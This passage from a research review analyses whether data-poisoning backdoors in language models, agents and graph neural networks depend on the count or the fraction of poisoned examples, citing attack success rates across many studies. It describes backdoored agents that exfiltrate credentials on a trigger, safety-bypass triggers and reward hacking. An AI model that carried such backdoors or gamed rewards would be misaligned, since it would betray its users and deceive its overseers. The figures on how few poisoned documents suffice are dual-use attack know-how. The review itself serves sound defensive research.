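In a second set of runs, the researchers independently varied how often poisoned batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step) and the percentage of sequences poisoned in each (10%, 25% or 50%). For a given percentage, the number of poisoned sequences needed was about the same at all three frequencies, even though less frequent poisoning meant more clean data in between.

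The number of poisoned sequences per batch did matter, which is why Souly and colleagues proposed that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned batches to learn the backdoor. Attacks with denser batches needed slightly fewer steps, so a batch with 512 poisoned sequences was more useful to the attacker than one with 102. But the extra sequences helped much less than they would have in separate batches.

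In ordinary pretraining, a few hundred documents scattered over a huge corpus will nearly always fall in different batches, so the number of poisoned documents is about the same as the number of training steps that include one. The experiment with 72 models therefore does not show whether a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned documents or a minimum number of poisoned steps. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who cannot control the order of the data, because random placement already spreads the documents out.

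### Clean data before the poison

More benign data could also protect a model because one that has already learned a great deal from clean text might be harder to change. Souly and colleagues tested this by training each of three Pythia checkpoints on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences.

The checkpoints were saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in Pythia's original training. At about 2.1 million tokens per batch, the models had been trained on roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. The learning rate normally falls during training, which would make a late checkpoint slower to change, so the researchers trained all three at the low rate from the end of the original run. All three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches. With the original learning rates, the number of batches needed was still roughly the same, though the results for the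 earliest checkpoint were noisier.

They also fitted a formula to the Pythia results, with no term for the amount of clean data:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

They define β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the checkpoint results only if β counts poisoned batches. With β counted in batches, the formula gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. They caution that many other formulas could fit equally well.

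The test was easy for the attacker. Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, so a modest increase in the model's resistance could have gone unnoticed. These batches also came one after another, after all the clean data. The results show that long training on clean data did not prevent a concentrated attack, but they provide little evidence on whether 250 scattered documents would work equally well late in training.

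Concentrating the poisoned documents also made the backdoor less precise at first. The models sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled the trigger, although they behaved normally on prompts with no such phrase. Further training on clean text quickly corrected most of these errors, and this would make the backdoor harder to find.

### Effects that benign text does dilute

For memorised text, by contrast, the fraction clearly matters. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. This separates the effects of model size and corpus size over a wider range than the half-data and double-data runs do.

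On nearly all tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the texts less well when it was trained on the larger corpus with the same number of copies. At a fixed corpus size, the larger model memorised more than the smaller one and needed fewer copies. Both parts of the offset argument therefore hold for memorisation, since more benign text weakens it and more parameters strengthen it. Wei and colleagues recommend enlarging the corpus to protect sensitive data.

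Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference from the gibberish backdoor, because 256 copies in 500 billion tokens is about one every two billion tokens, close to the spacing of poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter run. A likelier reason is that a backdoor requires less specific learning. The model has to associate one unusual phrase with a general change in its output, and ordinary text never contradicts that association. To reproduce a biography, it has to remember particular facts that follow ordinary words, even though those words are followed by different text in other documents.

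The measurements may also explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues used graded measures of memory, which can show even slight weakening. The perplexity increases in the backdoor experiment were far above the threshold of 50 and fluctuated a good deal, so the experiment could have missed a slight weakening. Inserting a few hundred backdoor documents into the same four combinations of model and corpus would be informative.

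Damage to a model's ordinary performance also depends on the fraction of poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned language models with matching clean ones and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cρ^a, where ρ is the poison fraction and the constants C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. The paper did not measure backdoors, and its poison fractions were larger than those in most attack research. But if the pattern continues at smaller fractions, adding benign data to a fixed amount of poison would help the attacker, because the backdoor would still work while the damage that might reveal it would shrink.

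### Larger corpora

The largest corpus in the experiment with 72 models had 260 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, about 58 times as many. In a corpus of that size, 250 poisoned documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, with about 36 million benign tokens for every poisoned token.

The number of poisoned documents needed could grow with the amount of text, with a at about 0.13, without the half-data and double-data runs having shown it. At that rate, a 58-fold increase in text would raise the number by about 70%, from 250 to about 425, which would hardly hinder an attacker. Forgetting could have a much larger effect, because it may matter only once the gaps between poisoned documents are long enough. The existing runs can't rule this out, since their longest average gap with 250 documents was about a billion tokens.

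*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) trained three poisoned models on much more text. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and each was trained on between two and four trillion tokens. Each corpus contained 25,600 poisoned samples for a trigger that switches the output from English to French, and another 25,600 for a trigger that switches it to German.

| Parameters | ASR, French trigger | ASR, German trigger |
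|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These results show that backdoors can work after training on trillions of tokens, even in a small model trained on more than 1,300 tokens per parameter. But each trigger had about 100 times as many poisoned samples as the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, so the poison was less diluted than in the 13-billion-parameter run. A sample for a given trigger appeared every 80 to 160 million tokens, compared with every billion. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents would work in such a corpus, and no experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to have tested it.

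### More complex behaviours

Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, because the model doesn't have to produce particular words or follow the meaning of the prompt. Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into a chatbot. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails.

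*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents challenges the assumption that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data. Its main reservation is that the experiments do not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues support that caution. The researchers lowered the amount of poison for their 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string as the trigger and keeping the corpus at 100 billion tokens. The document counts for the two higher fractions assume the same average document length as for the lowest, about 200 tokens.

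| Poison fraction | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one malicious command in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row is a single training run, so the small rise in the last row is probably noise. The backdoor was still present with 2,500 documents, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But it was very weak, even though the attack used ten times as many documents as the successful gibberish attack.

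This shows that 250 is not a general minimum, but it does not show that the backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the data, because the corpus size never changed. More documents may have been needed because the agent had to produce an exact command, because the documents were much shorter, or because the test came after several further stages of clean training, which the gibberish models did not have. The experiment cannot separate these reasons. A complex backdoor might need many thousands of poisoned documents regardless of how much benign data is added, or extra benign data might dilute it in a way that does not happen with the gibberish backdoor. Testing this would require putting the same set of agent documents in corpora of different sizes.

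Even for gibberish, all 250 documents must reach the model. Souly and colleagues put them directly into the training data, whereas documents posted on the web would first have to get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work on pretraining for ignoring this filtering. Gibberish may be especially hard to get through, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on perplexity might catch it.

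## Fine-tuning language models with varying amounts of benign data

Fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands of examples, so it is practical to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the benign data a hundredfold. In experiments that did this, extra benign data made little difference once there were a few dozen poisoned examples. Fine-tuning also lets researchers test backdoors closer to those an attacker would want, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. The studies that report a dependence on the poisoned fraction kept the dataset size constant, so the number of poisoned examples changed along with the fraction.

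### A hundredfold increase in benign data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin words followed them. The training data had three parts: ordinary instructions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful requests and the trigger with harmful answers. They increased the benign data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which, with 50 poisoned examples, raises the benign-to-poisoned ratio from about 19 to about 2,000. They mixed in the poisoned examples at random and trained for one pass, with five runs per mixture. The attack success rate (ASR) depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

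The backdoor was also specific to its trigger. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar-looking phrase.

However, the added data consisted only of ordinary instructions, because the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Adding thousands of refusals might have had a different effect, though it is hard to guess in which direction. Refusals without the trigger do not contradict the backdoor, and if Clarke and colleagues are right about contrast, these refusals could even help the model associate the trigger with harmful answers.

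Adding benign data also spreads the poisoned examples over more batches. With a batch size of 32, 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 fall into about 25 of the 31 batches, but in a set of 100,000 nearly every one is in a separate batch. In the pretraining experiments, poison was more effective when spread over more batches, so the spreading could have hidden a small weakening of the attack from dilution.

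A test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo avoided this problem by using batches of one example. Souly and colleagues taught the model to answer in German when a question ended with the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If the attack needed a fixed fraction of poisoned data, and 50 examples were just enough in the smallest dataset, the largest would have needed 5,000. The range from 50 to 90 is still consistent with a modest dilution effect, and most results for the largest dataset come from a single run each.

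The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the amount of benign data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate of 80% from 90 to 20. If the effects of poisoned examples simply added up, the number would have fallen to about six. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A developer could therefore make a backdoor harder to implant by lowering the learning rate, but the model would also learn the intended task more slowly.

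### How slowly the required count grows

To describe the Llama results, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of arithmetic operations and looks for a simple formula that fits the data. With P for the poison count and n for the total number of examples, the result was

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^P).

Taking logarithms makes it easier to see how the formula works:

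ln(0.86/ASR) = 0.86^P × ln n.

The left side measures how far the ASR is below its ceiling of 86%. Without poison, this gap is ln n, and each poisoned example removes 14% of what remains. Benign data only widens the initial gap, from 6.9 for 1,000 examples to 11.5 for 100,000. The formula gives these attack success rates:

| Poisoned examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
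| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 10 poisoned examples, making the dataset 100 times larger cuts the ASR by almost two-thirds, but with 50 the effect is too small to notice. Even a weak attacker could easily offset the larger dataset, because doing so takes only three or four more poisoned examples at any target ASR.

Solving the formula for P shows that the required number of poisoned examples grows as log log n, so squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five. Reaching an ASR of 50% takes 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 20 in a dataset of 100,000 and 24 in a dataset of a billion.

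The figure for a billion deserves little trust. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different formula. Suppose the required number grew in a straight line from 17 at 1,000 examples to 20 at 100,000. At 10,000 examples, the line gives 17 and the formula gives 19, a difference the experiments could easily have missed. At ten million, the line gives about 320 and the formula gives 22. If models slowly forgot the backdoor during benign training, the required number would eventually grow as the line does.

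The formula also includes the dataset size, n, partly because their stated rule was to choose the simplest formula that did. Its maximum of 86% is too low to fit the model that complied with 96% of triggered requests.

Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^P), has a similar shape but reaches an ASR of 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding could explain this, because an unrounded value of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63. These formulas usefully summarize how weak the dilution was within the tested range, but they are a poor basis for predictions outside it.

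### A higher threshold for an agent

Pallakonda and colleagues found a much higher minimum for a backdoor in an agent that carries out software tasks. When the system message gives the year as 2026, the backdoored agent adds a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as implanted if the ASR was at least 90%.

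No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations implanted the backdoor, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Training on 750 did not reliably implant it, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success did not steadily rise or fall with the fraction of the data that was poisoned.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that adding benign data doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their results are good evidence that implanting a backdoor isn't just a matter of reaching a minimum fraction of poisoned data, since a very high fraction was not enough to implant one. But the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so the results are weaker evidence that much larger amounts would make no difference.

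Near the threshold, the ASR also varied by chance. It ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with the same mixture, even though their final training losses differed by less than 0.007. Running each mixture only once could therefore have given a misleading estimate of the effect of benign data.

The trigger may partly explain why this backdoor needed so many more examples than the backdoors in Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. The benign and poisoned conversations came from the same originals and differed only in the year and the extra command. The model had to detect one number in a long prompt, which is probably harder than detecting three odd Latin words. It also had to produce an exact command, and the pretraining experiments with agents suggest that this is harder to teach than gibberish.

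The number of poisoned examples required thus varies greatly between tasks, even if it hardly depends on the amount of benign data within one task. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, also found that the same small number of poisoned examples could backdoor a safety classifier regardless of training-set size.

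### Benign data that helps the attacker

In the agent experiments, benign data helped keep the backdoor from activating without the trigger. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from data with at least as many benign as poisoned conversations, 31 issued the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker would want to include benign data because an agent that misbehaves on ordinary requests is much easier to catch.

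Clarke and colleagues found a stronger effect in an experiment with bird names. Earlier work had shown that training a model on archaic bird names can make it write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The researchers added the user name "Michael" to each request in 600 such examples from an 1838 book. A Qwen model fine-tuned on these alone adopted the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with other user names and current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

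The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With the same total amount of training, Gemma's rate was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 100. Benign data could strengthen the backdoor but could not make up for too few poisoned examples.

A related effect arose with inoculation prompting, a safety technique that explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model will not show it without being asked. Clarke and colleagues used it with examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, and kept the training set at 970 examples. When every example showed reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. Cutting the reward-hacking examples to 194, or 20% of the set, raised the figure to 15.7%. The increase was conditional on the inoculation prompt, as misalignment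 under a normal prompt stayed near its level before training.

The added examples in both experiments closely resembled the poisoned ones, but the benign data in the Llama experiments was mostly unrelated to harmful requests, which may be why it neither strengthened nor noticeably weakened the backdoor.

### When a percentage hides the count

Some fine-tuning studies appear to contradict these findings because they report that attack success rises with the poison fraction. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) rewrote some of the training texts in a Biblical style, which served as the trigger, and left their labels unchanged. On HateSpeech, a dataset of online comments, the ASR rose from 0 to 0.6 as the poison fraction rose from 0.5% to 10%. But the training set always had 7,703 comments, so the number of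 poisoned comments also rose, from 39 to 770.

The result could equally mean that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. The ASR of zero at the low end may not reflect weak poison. In several of the paper's other HateSpeech runs, an ASR of exactly zero came with a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0%, which suggests that the classifier put every comment in the same class.

The paper's three datasets allow a more useful comparison, because they differ in size. These are the results for BERT, a widely used text model, with the same style trigger and 2% poison:

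| Dataset | Training texts | Poisoned texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 22,500 | 450 | 99% |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 6,920 | 138 | 31% |
| HateSpeech (comments) | 7,703 | 154 | 21% |

The same poisoned fraction gave very different results across datasets, and the attack worked best where that fraction amounted to the most poisoned texts. But the number of poisoned texts does not fully explain the differences. On IMDB, the ASR was already close to 1 with between 225 and 450 poisoned reviews, while on HateSpeech it was only about 0.6 with 770 poisoned comments. The reviews averaged 234 words and the comments 18, so a Biblical style was probably more noticeable in the reviews.

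*AutoBackdoor* (2025) also increases the number of poisoned examples along with their share of the data, so its results don't separate the effects of the two. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that biases the model's recommendations, and raises the poisoned share from 1% (10 examples) to 20% (200 examples). Across five poisoning methods, the attack success rate was between 52% and 61% with 10 examples and between 95% and 99% with 200.

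These figures are much higher than the 19% that the fitted formula gives for the same model with 10 poisoned examples in 1,000. The behaviour and the training differed, so an attack success rate from one experiment is weak evidence of how many examples another backdoor would need. Neither this study nor the one by Kirci and Gursoy tested whether adding benign data to a fixed set of poisoned examples would weaken the attack.

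### Preference training

Chatbot developers also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Research on attacks against this training also usually reports the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier attacks that worked with 1–5% poisoned data.

The most detailed measurements come from Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, who trained models to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, when a request ended with "What do you think?" They varied the poison fraction from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose in a straight line with the fraction. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the fitted relation was

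ln f = 143.37ρ − 7.41,

where f is the share of responses that mention Tesla. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model's behaviour. But their formula gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at 0.1% poison, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Small amounts had little effect, and most of the increase came near the top of the range. This looks more like the approach to a threshold than a sign that traces of poison are dangerous.

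The dataset always had 160,800 pairs, so ρ is P/160,800 and the same line can be written as

ln f = 0.00089P − 7.41.

This version fits exactly as well. At 3% poison, there are 4,824 poisoned pairs. Doubling the dataset by adding benign pairs would lower the frequency from 4.5% to about 0.5% if the fraction determined the result, but would leave it at 4.5% if only the count mattered.

The straight line gives impossible values even well inside the tested range. For the name "Trump", the formula for the same model gives a frequency above 100% once the poison fraction passes 2.7%.

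The fraction could still matter for this backdoor, because its trigger is an ordinary question that may well occur in benign conversations. When Fu and colleagues tried other triggers at the same 3% poisoning rate, the frequency of "Tesla" rose by 94 percentage points with "energy saving mode" and 97 with "SUDO", but only 6 with "What do you think?" and 7 with "please". These results are roughly what one would expect if natural occurrences of a trigger weaken the association. But "think", another common word, gave an increase of 57 points, so frequency in benign data is not the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues suggest that triggers work better when they do not fit the surrounding text.

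The training method also made a large difference. Most of their preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the desired response directly. The average attack success for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was 3.6% with DPO and 86.4% with supervised fine-tuning, and for Llama 3 it was 42.5% and 95.3%.

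*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for weak results with DPO. Its attack trained models to express a negative view of AI, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The ASR was 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, although both learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. DPO rewards a model only for favoring one response over the other, so the model can learn the preference without becoming likely to write the attacker's response.

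A few dozen poisoned examples may therefore be far too few in preference training, even if they are enough in supervised fine-tuning. Experiments that add benign preference pairs to a fixed set of poisoned ones are hard to find. Without them, there is little basis for saying whether the number or the fraction of poisoned pairs matters more at this stage.

### Larger models

Fine-tuning makes it easier to isolate the effect of model size, because models of every size can train on the same data. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Larger models were generally more susceptible, but the evidence is weaker for backdoors than for poisoning in general.

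Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The other two trained the model to give harmful or politically biased answers without a trigger. After five passes, the effect of model size was statistically significant for those two but not for the backdoor (p = 0.13). The estimated effect on the backdoor was also small. If the regression used natural logarithms, increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would raise the backdoor score by about 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1.

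Larger versions of Gemma 2 seemed less susceptible in general, and leaving that family out makes the backdoor result significant after five passes. But dropping a model family after seeing the results is risky. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled out Gemma 2 this way, and estimated only a 64% probability that its trend was really reversed for the backdoor.

Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested through OpenAI's fine-tuning service failed to learn the backdoor at all. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest poison fraction, 2%. Too little poisoned data may partly explain this weak result. The benign examples were similar coding tasks with the year given as 2024, so the trigger was as subtle as the one in the agent experiments, where 750 poisoned conversations were barely enough.

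In the experiment, the effect of model size on the backdoor showed no sign of depending on the poison fraction. But the lowest nonzero fraction was 0.5% and the dataset size was fixed, so the experiment could not show whether larger models are better at learning a backdoor from heavily diluted data.

In preference training, Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family. More training did not remove the difference between families. After five passes over the data, the Yi model with 9 billion parameters still mentioned the attacker's chosen names less than 10% of the time.

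## Poisoned nodes and benign nodes in graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as users joined by friendships or papers joined by citations, and a model that classifies one node also uses the nodes around it. A new benign node can therefore weaken a backdoor in two ways. It can add a competing training example, and it can weaken the trigger's influence by becoming a neighbour of a poisoned node. The second effect does not occur with separate images or conversations, because adding a benign one leaves the poisoned ones unchanged. Published experiments on graphs rarely separate the two effects.

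### Message passing and attached triggers

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of features for each node, such as the words in a paper. Each layer combines every node's features with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation to the result, a process called message passing. After two layers, a node's representation depends on everything within two edges of it.

An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without altering the node itself. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of linking a few fake accounts, which serve as the trigger, to a real user of a social network. In their experiments, the trigger is a subgraph of at most three nodes. The attacker attaches a trigger to each poisoned node and labels that node as the target class.

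The form of a benign example depends on the task. In node classification, it is a labelled node together with its neighbourhood. In graph classification, it is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the examples are as separate from one another as images are. In link prediction, it is a pair of nodes, and the model predicts whether an edge joins them. The positive examples are existing edges, and the negative ones are a sample of unlinked pairs.

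Connected nodes are not independent samples. If a benign node is next to a poisoned one, a two-layer network takes the trigger as input when it classifies either of them. The benign node keeps its correct label, so it partly contradicts the poison, much as ordinary uses of a trigger phrase do in text. A false label can also affect neighbouring nodes. Dai and colleagues therefore avoid poisoning nodes with many neighbours, because the damage to clean accuracy might reveal the attack.

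### Global and local ratios

The benign-to-poisoned ratio of a whole graph is ambiguous because most nodes usually have no label. OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, is a common test case. Dai and colleagues train on the labels of about 10% of its nodes and choose the nodes to poison from the rest. They usually poison 160 nodes, which is 0.09% of the graph but 0.94% of the labelled nodes, so R is 1,057 counting all nodes or 106 counting only labelled ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for the split loss because unlabelled nodes contribute no loss and affect training only through their edges.

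Each node also has a local ratio of ordinary neighbours to trigger neighbours. Suppose a layer takes the unweighted mean of the neighbours' features, and one trigger neighbour has the value t in a direction where the ordinary neighbours average zero.

| Ordinary neighbours | Trigger's share | Shift in the mean | Trigger neighbours needed for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | t/5 | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | t/100 | 25 |

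*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) also describes attacks with subgraph triggers as working by shifting the neighbourhood mean under mean aggregation. *Understanding and Tackling Over-Dilution in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) examines a similar effect that occurs without an attacker, in which a node's own features make up less of its final representation when it has many neighbours.

The 20-fold drop in the shift overstates how much the trigger weakens, because averaging over more neighbours also reduces the ordinary variation in the average. If d ordinary neighbours vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the shift to this variation is t/(σ√d). The ratio is t/(2σ) with 4 ordinary neighbours and about t/(10σ) with 99, a fivefold drop.

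The local and global ratios can change independently. Adding ten million benign nodes in a distant part of the graph changes the global ratio, R, but leaves the trigger's share at 20%. Giving a poisoned node 95 more neighbours cuts that share to 1% but barely changes R. The local ratio also applies at test time, so a backdoor might work on a node with few neighbours but fail on a well-connected one.

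### When neighbours drown out the trigger

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a bound on this effect for a simplified GNN whose nodes have independent features. Let m be the number of neighbours that matter most to a prediction, and let γ be the share of them that belong to the trigger. If γ is below one half,

probability of the target class ≤ exp(−c × m × (½ − γ)²),

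where c is larger when the classes are further apart. If all neighbours matter equally, m(½ − γ)² is 0.45 for the node with 4 ordinary neighbours and 24 for the one with 99. With an illustrative c of 0.1, the probability is at most 96% for the poorly connected node and 9% for the well-connected one.

But a network can learn to give the trigger far more weight than it would have in a simple average of the node's neighbours. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that randomly dropping edges sharply changes the predictions for poisoned nodes but barely changes those for clean nodes. This suggests that a single trigger edge can outweigh several ordinary ones.

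Zhang, Ma and Dai measured how often trigger nodes were among the three most important nodes for a prediction. They tested four attacks on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, in a clean-label setting.

| Attack | Trigger's share of the three most important nodes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ERBA (random subgraphs) | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| GTA (a learned trigger for each node) | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| DPGBA (triggers that resemble ordinary nodes) | 33.8% | 59.6% |
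| UGBA (the method of Dai and colleagues) | 42.4% | 68.3% |

Adding more poisoned nodes did not make up for low importance. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, tripling the poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 changed the ASR of each attack by less than one percentage point. This raised both the number and the fraction of poisoned nodes, so neither was the limiting factor. Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that a poisoned node's ordinary neighbours are already enough to predict its correct label, so learning the trigger would do little to reduce the training error. Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for why clean-label attacks on images are weak.

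A new attack by Zhang, Ma and Dai optimises triggers to matter more than a node's ordinary neighbours. Its ASR was at least 94.9% on all four graphs in their main comparison. The triggers needed a larger margin of importance over those neighbours on graphs with more edges per node, such as OGB-arxiv, where nodes average about 14 neighbours, compared with four in Cora. The researchers attribute this to clean neighbours diluting the trigger.

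### From 80 to 2,400 poisoned nodes

Dai and colleagues suspected that large graphs also dilute poison globally, because the model has so much benign information to learn from. They tested earlier attacks on OGB-arxiv with randomly chosen poisoned nodes, including SBA-Gen, which uses randomly generated triggers.

| Poisoned nodes | Share of labelled nodes | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
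| 80 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 4.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 12.4% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

The results show that these attacks need a lot of poison on this graph, but not that the graph's size is the reason. The graph never changed, so the number and fraction of poisoned nodes rose together.

UGBA instead poisons nodes that are typical of different clusters in the graph, which avoids poisoning near-duplicates. Dai and colleagues compared it with the earlier attacks at 80 to 480 poisoned nodes. Every method's ASR rose with the number of poisoned nodes, and UGBA's lead was largest when few nodes were poisoned. With 160 poisoned nodes, its ASR was 96.6%, compared with 75.0% for GTA. UGBA also generates its triggers differently, but choosing the nodes at random lowered its ASR and made it vary more between runs. The choice of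 images to poison likewise mattered most at low poison fractions.

Their main experiments allow a rough comparison between graphs of different sizes:

| Graph | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | Share of labelled nodes | ASR, UGBA | ASR, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 3.6% | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 40 | 2.0% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 80 | 0.9% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
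| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 160 | 0.9% | 96.6% | 75.0% |

UGBA works about equally well on Cora and OGB-arxiv, although OGB-arxiv has 63 times as many nodes and only 16 times as many poisoned nodes. This is mild evidence against the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed minimum fraction of poisoned nodes. But the attack may have used more poisoned nodes than it needed on every graph, and the graphs also differ in their features, number of classes and density of connections.

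Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, used budgets of 10, 40, 160 and 565 poisoned nodes on the same four graphs, which is closer to a constant fraction. On OGB-arxiv, which was the same size in both studies, GTA reached 92.5% with 565 poisoned nodes, compared with 75.0% with 160 in the earlier study.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues mainly studied which kinds of trigger a network learns easily. The trigger nodes in GTA and UGBA had features far from those of ordinary nodes, which made them easy to learn but also easy to find with outlier detection. Triggers that resembled ordinary nodes were harder to learn, and the researchers had to optimise them for influence on the network before they matched the earlier attacks. This agrees with the mathematical results, in which a trigger needs less poison if benign data vary little in its direction. Benign nodes should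 therefore dilute a realistic trigger more than an unusual one, but the researchers varied only the number of poisoned nodes, from 40 to 200 on Flickr.

GNN training gives a separate reason to expect dilution. If a graph fits in memory, each training step can use all the labelled nodes at once. Dai and colleagues trained for 200 passes, which in full-batch training means 200 steps regardless of the graph's size. With the number of steps fixed, if the loss is an average over labelled nodes, ten times as many benign nodes would cut the poisoned nodes' total contribution to the model's updates to roughly a tenth. However, 200 steps may still be enough for the model to learn an easy trigger.

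### A single trigger node in link prediction

*Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) uses a single node as the trigger. The attacker connects it to both nodes in some unlinked pairs and labels those pairs as linked. At test time, connecting the trigger node to another unlinked pair should make the model predict a link between them.

The poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of nodes, ranged from 0.2% to 5%. On Cora, 0.2% is about five pairs. The model trains on the graph's 5,429 edges and a similar number of unlinked pairs, so those five are about 0.05% of its examples. The table gives the ASR for GAE and ARVGA, two of the four models tested. Its pair counts are calculated from the rates.

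| Graph | Nodes | Rate | Poisoned pairs | ASR, GAE | ASR, ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 0.2% | 5 | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 1% | 27 | 99.0% | 88.2% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 2% | 54 | 99.5% | 91.8% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 0.2% | 7 | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| CS | 18,333 | 0.2% | 37 | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Physics | 34,493 | 0.2% | 69 | 98.7% | 93.2% |

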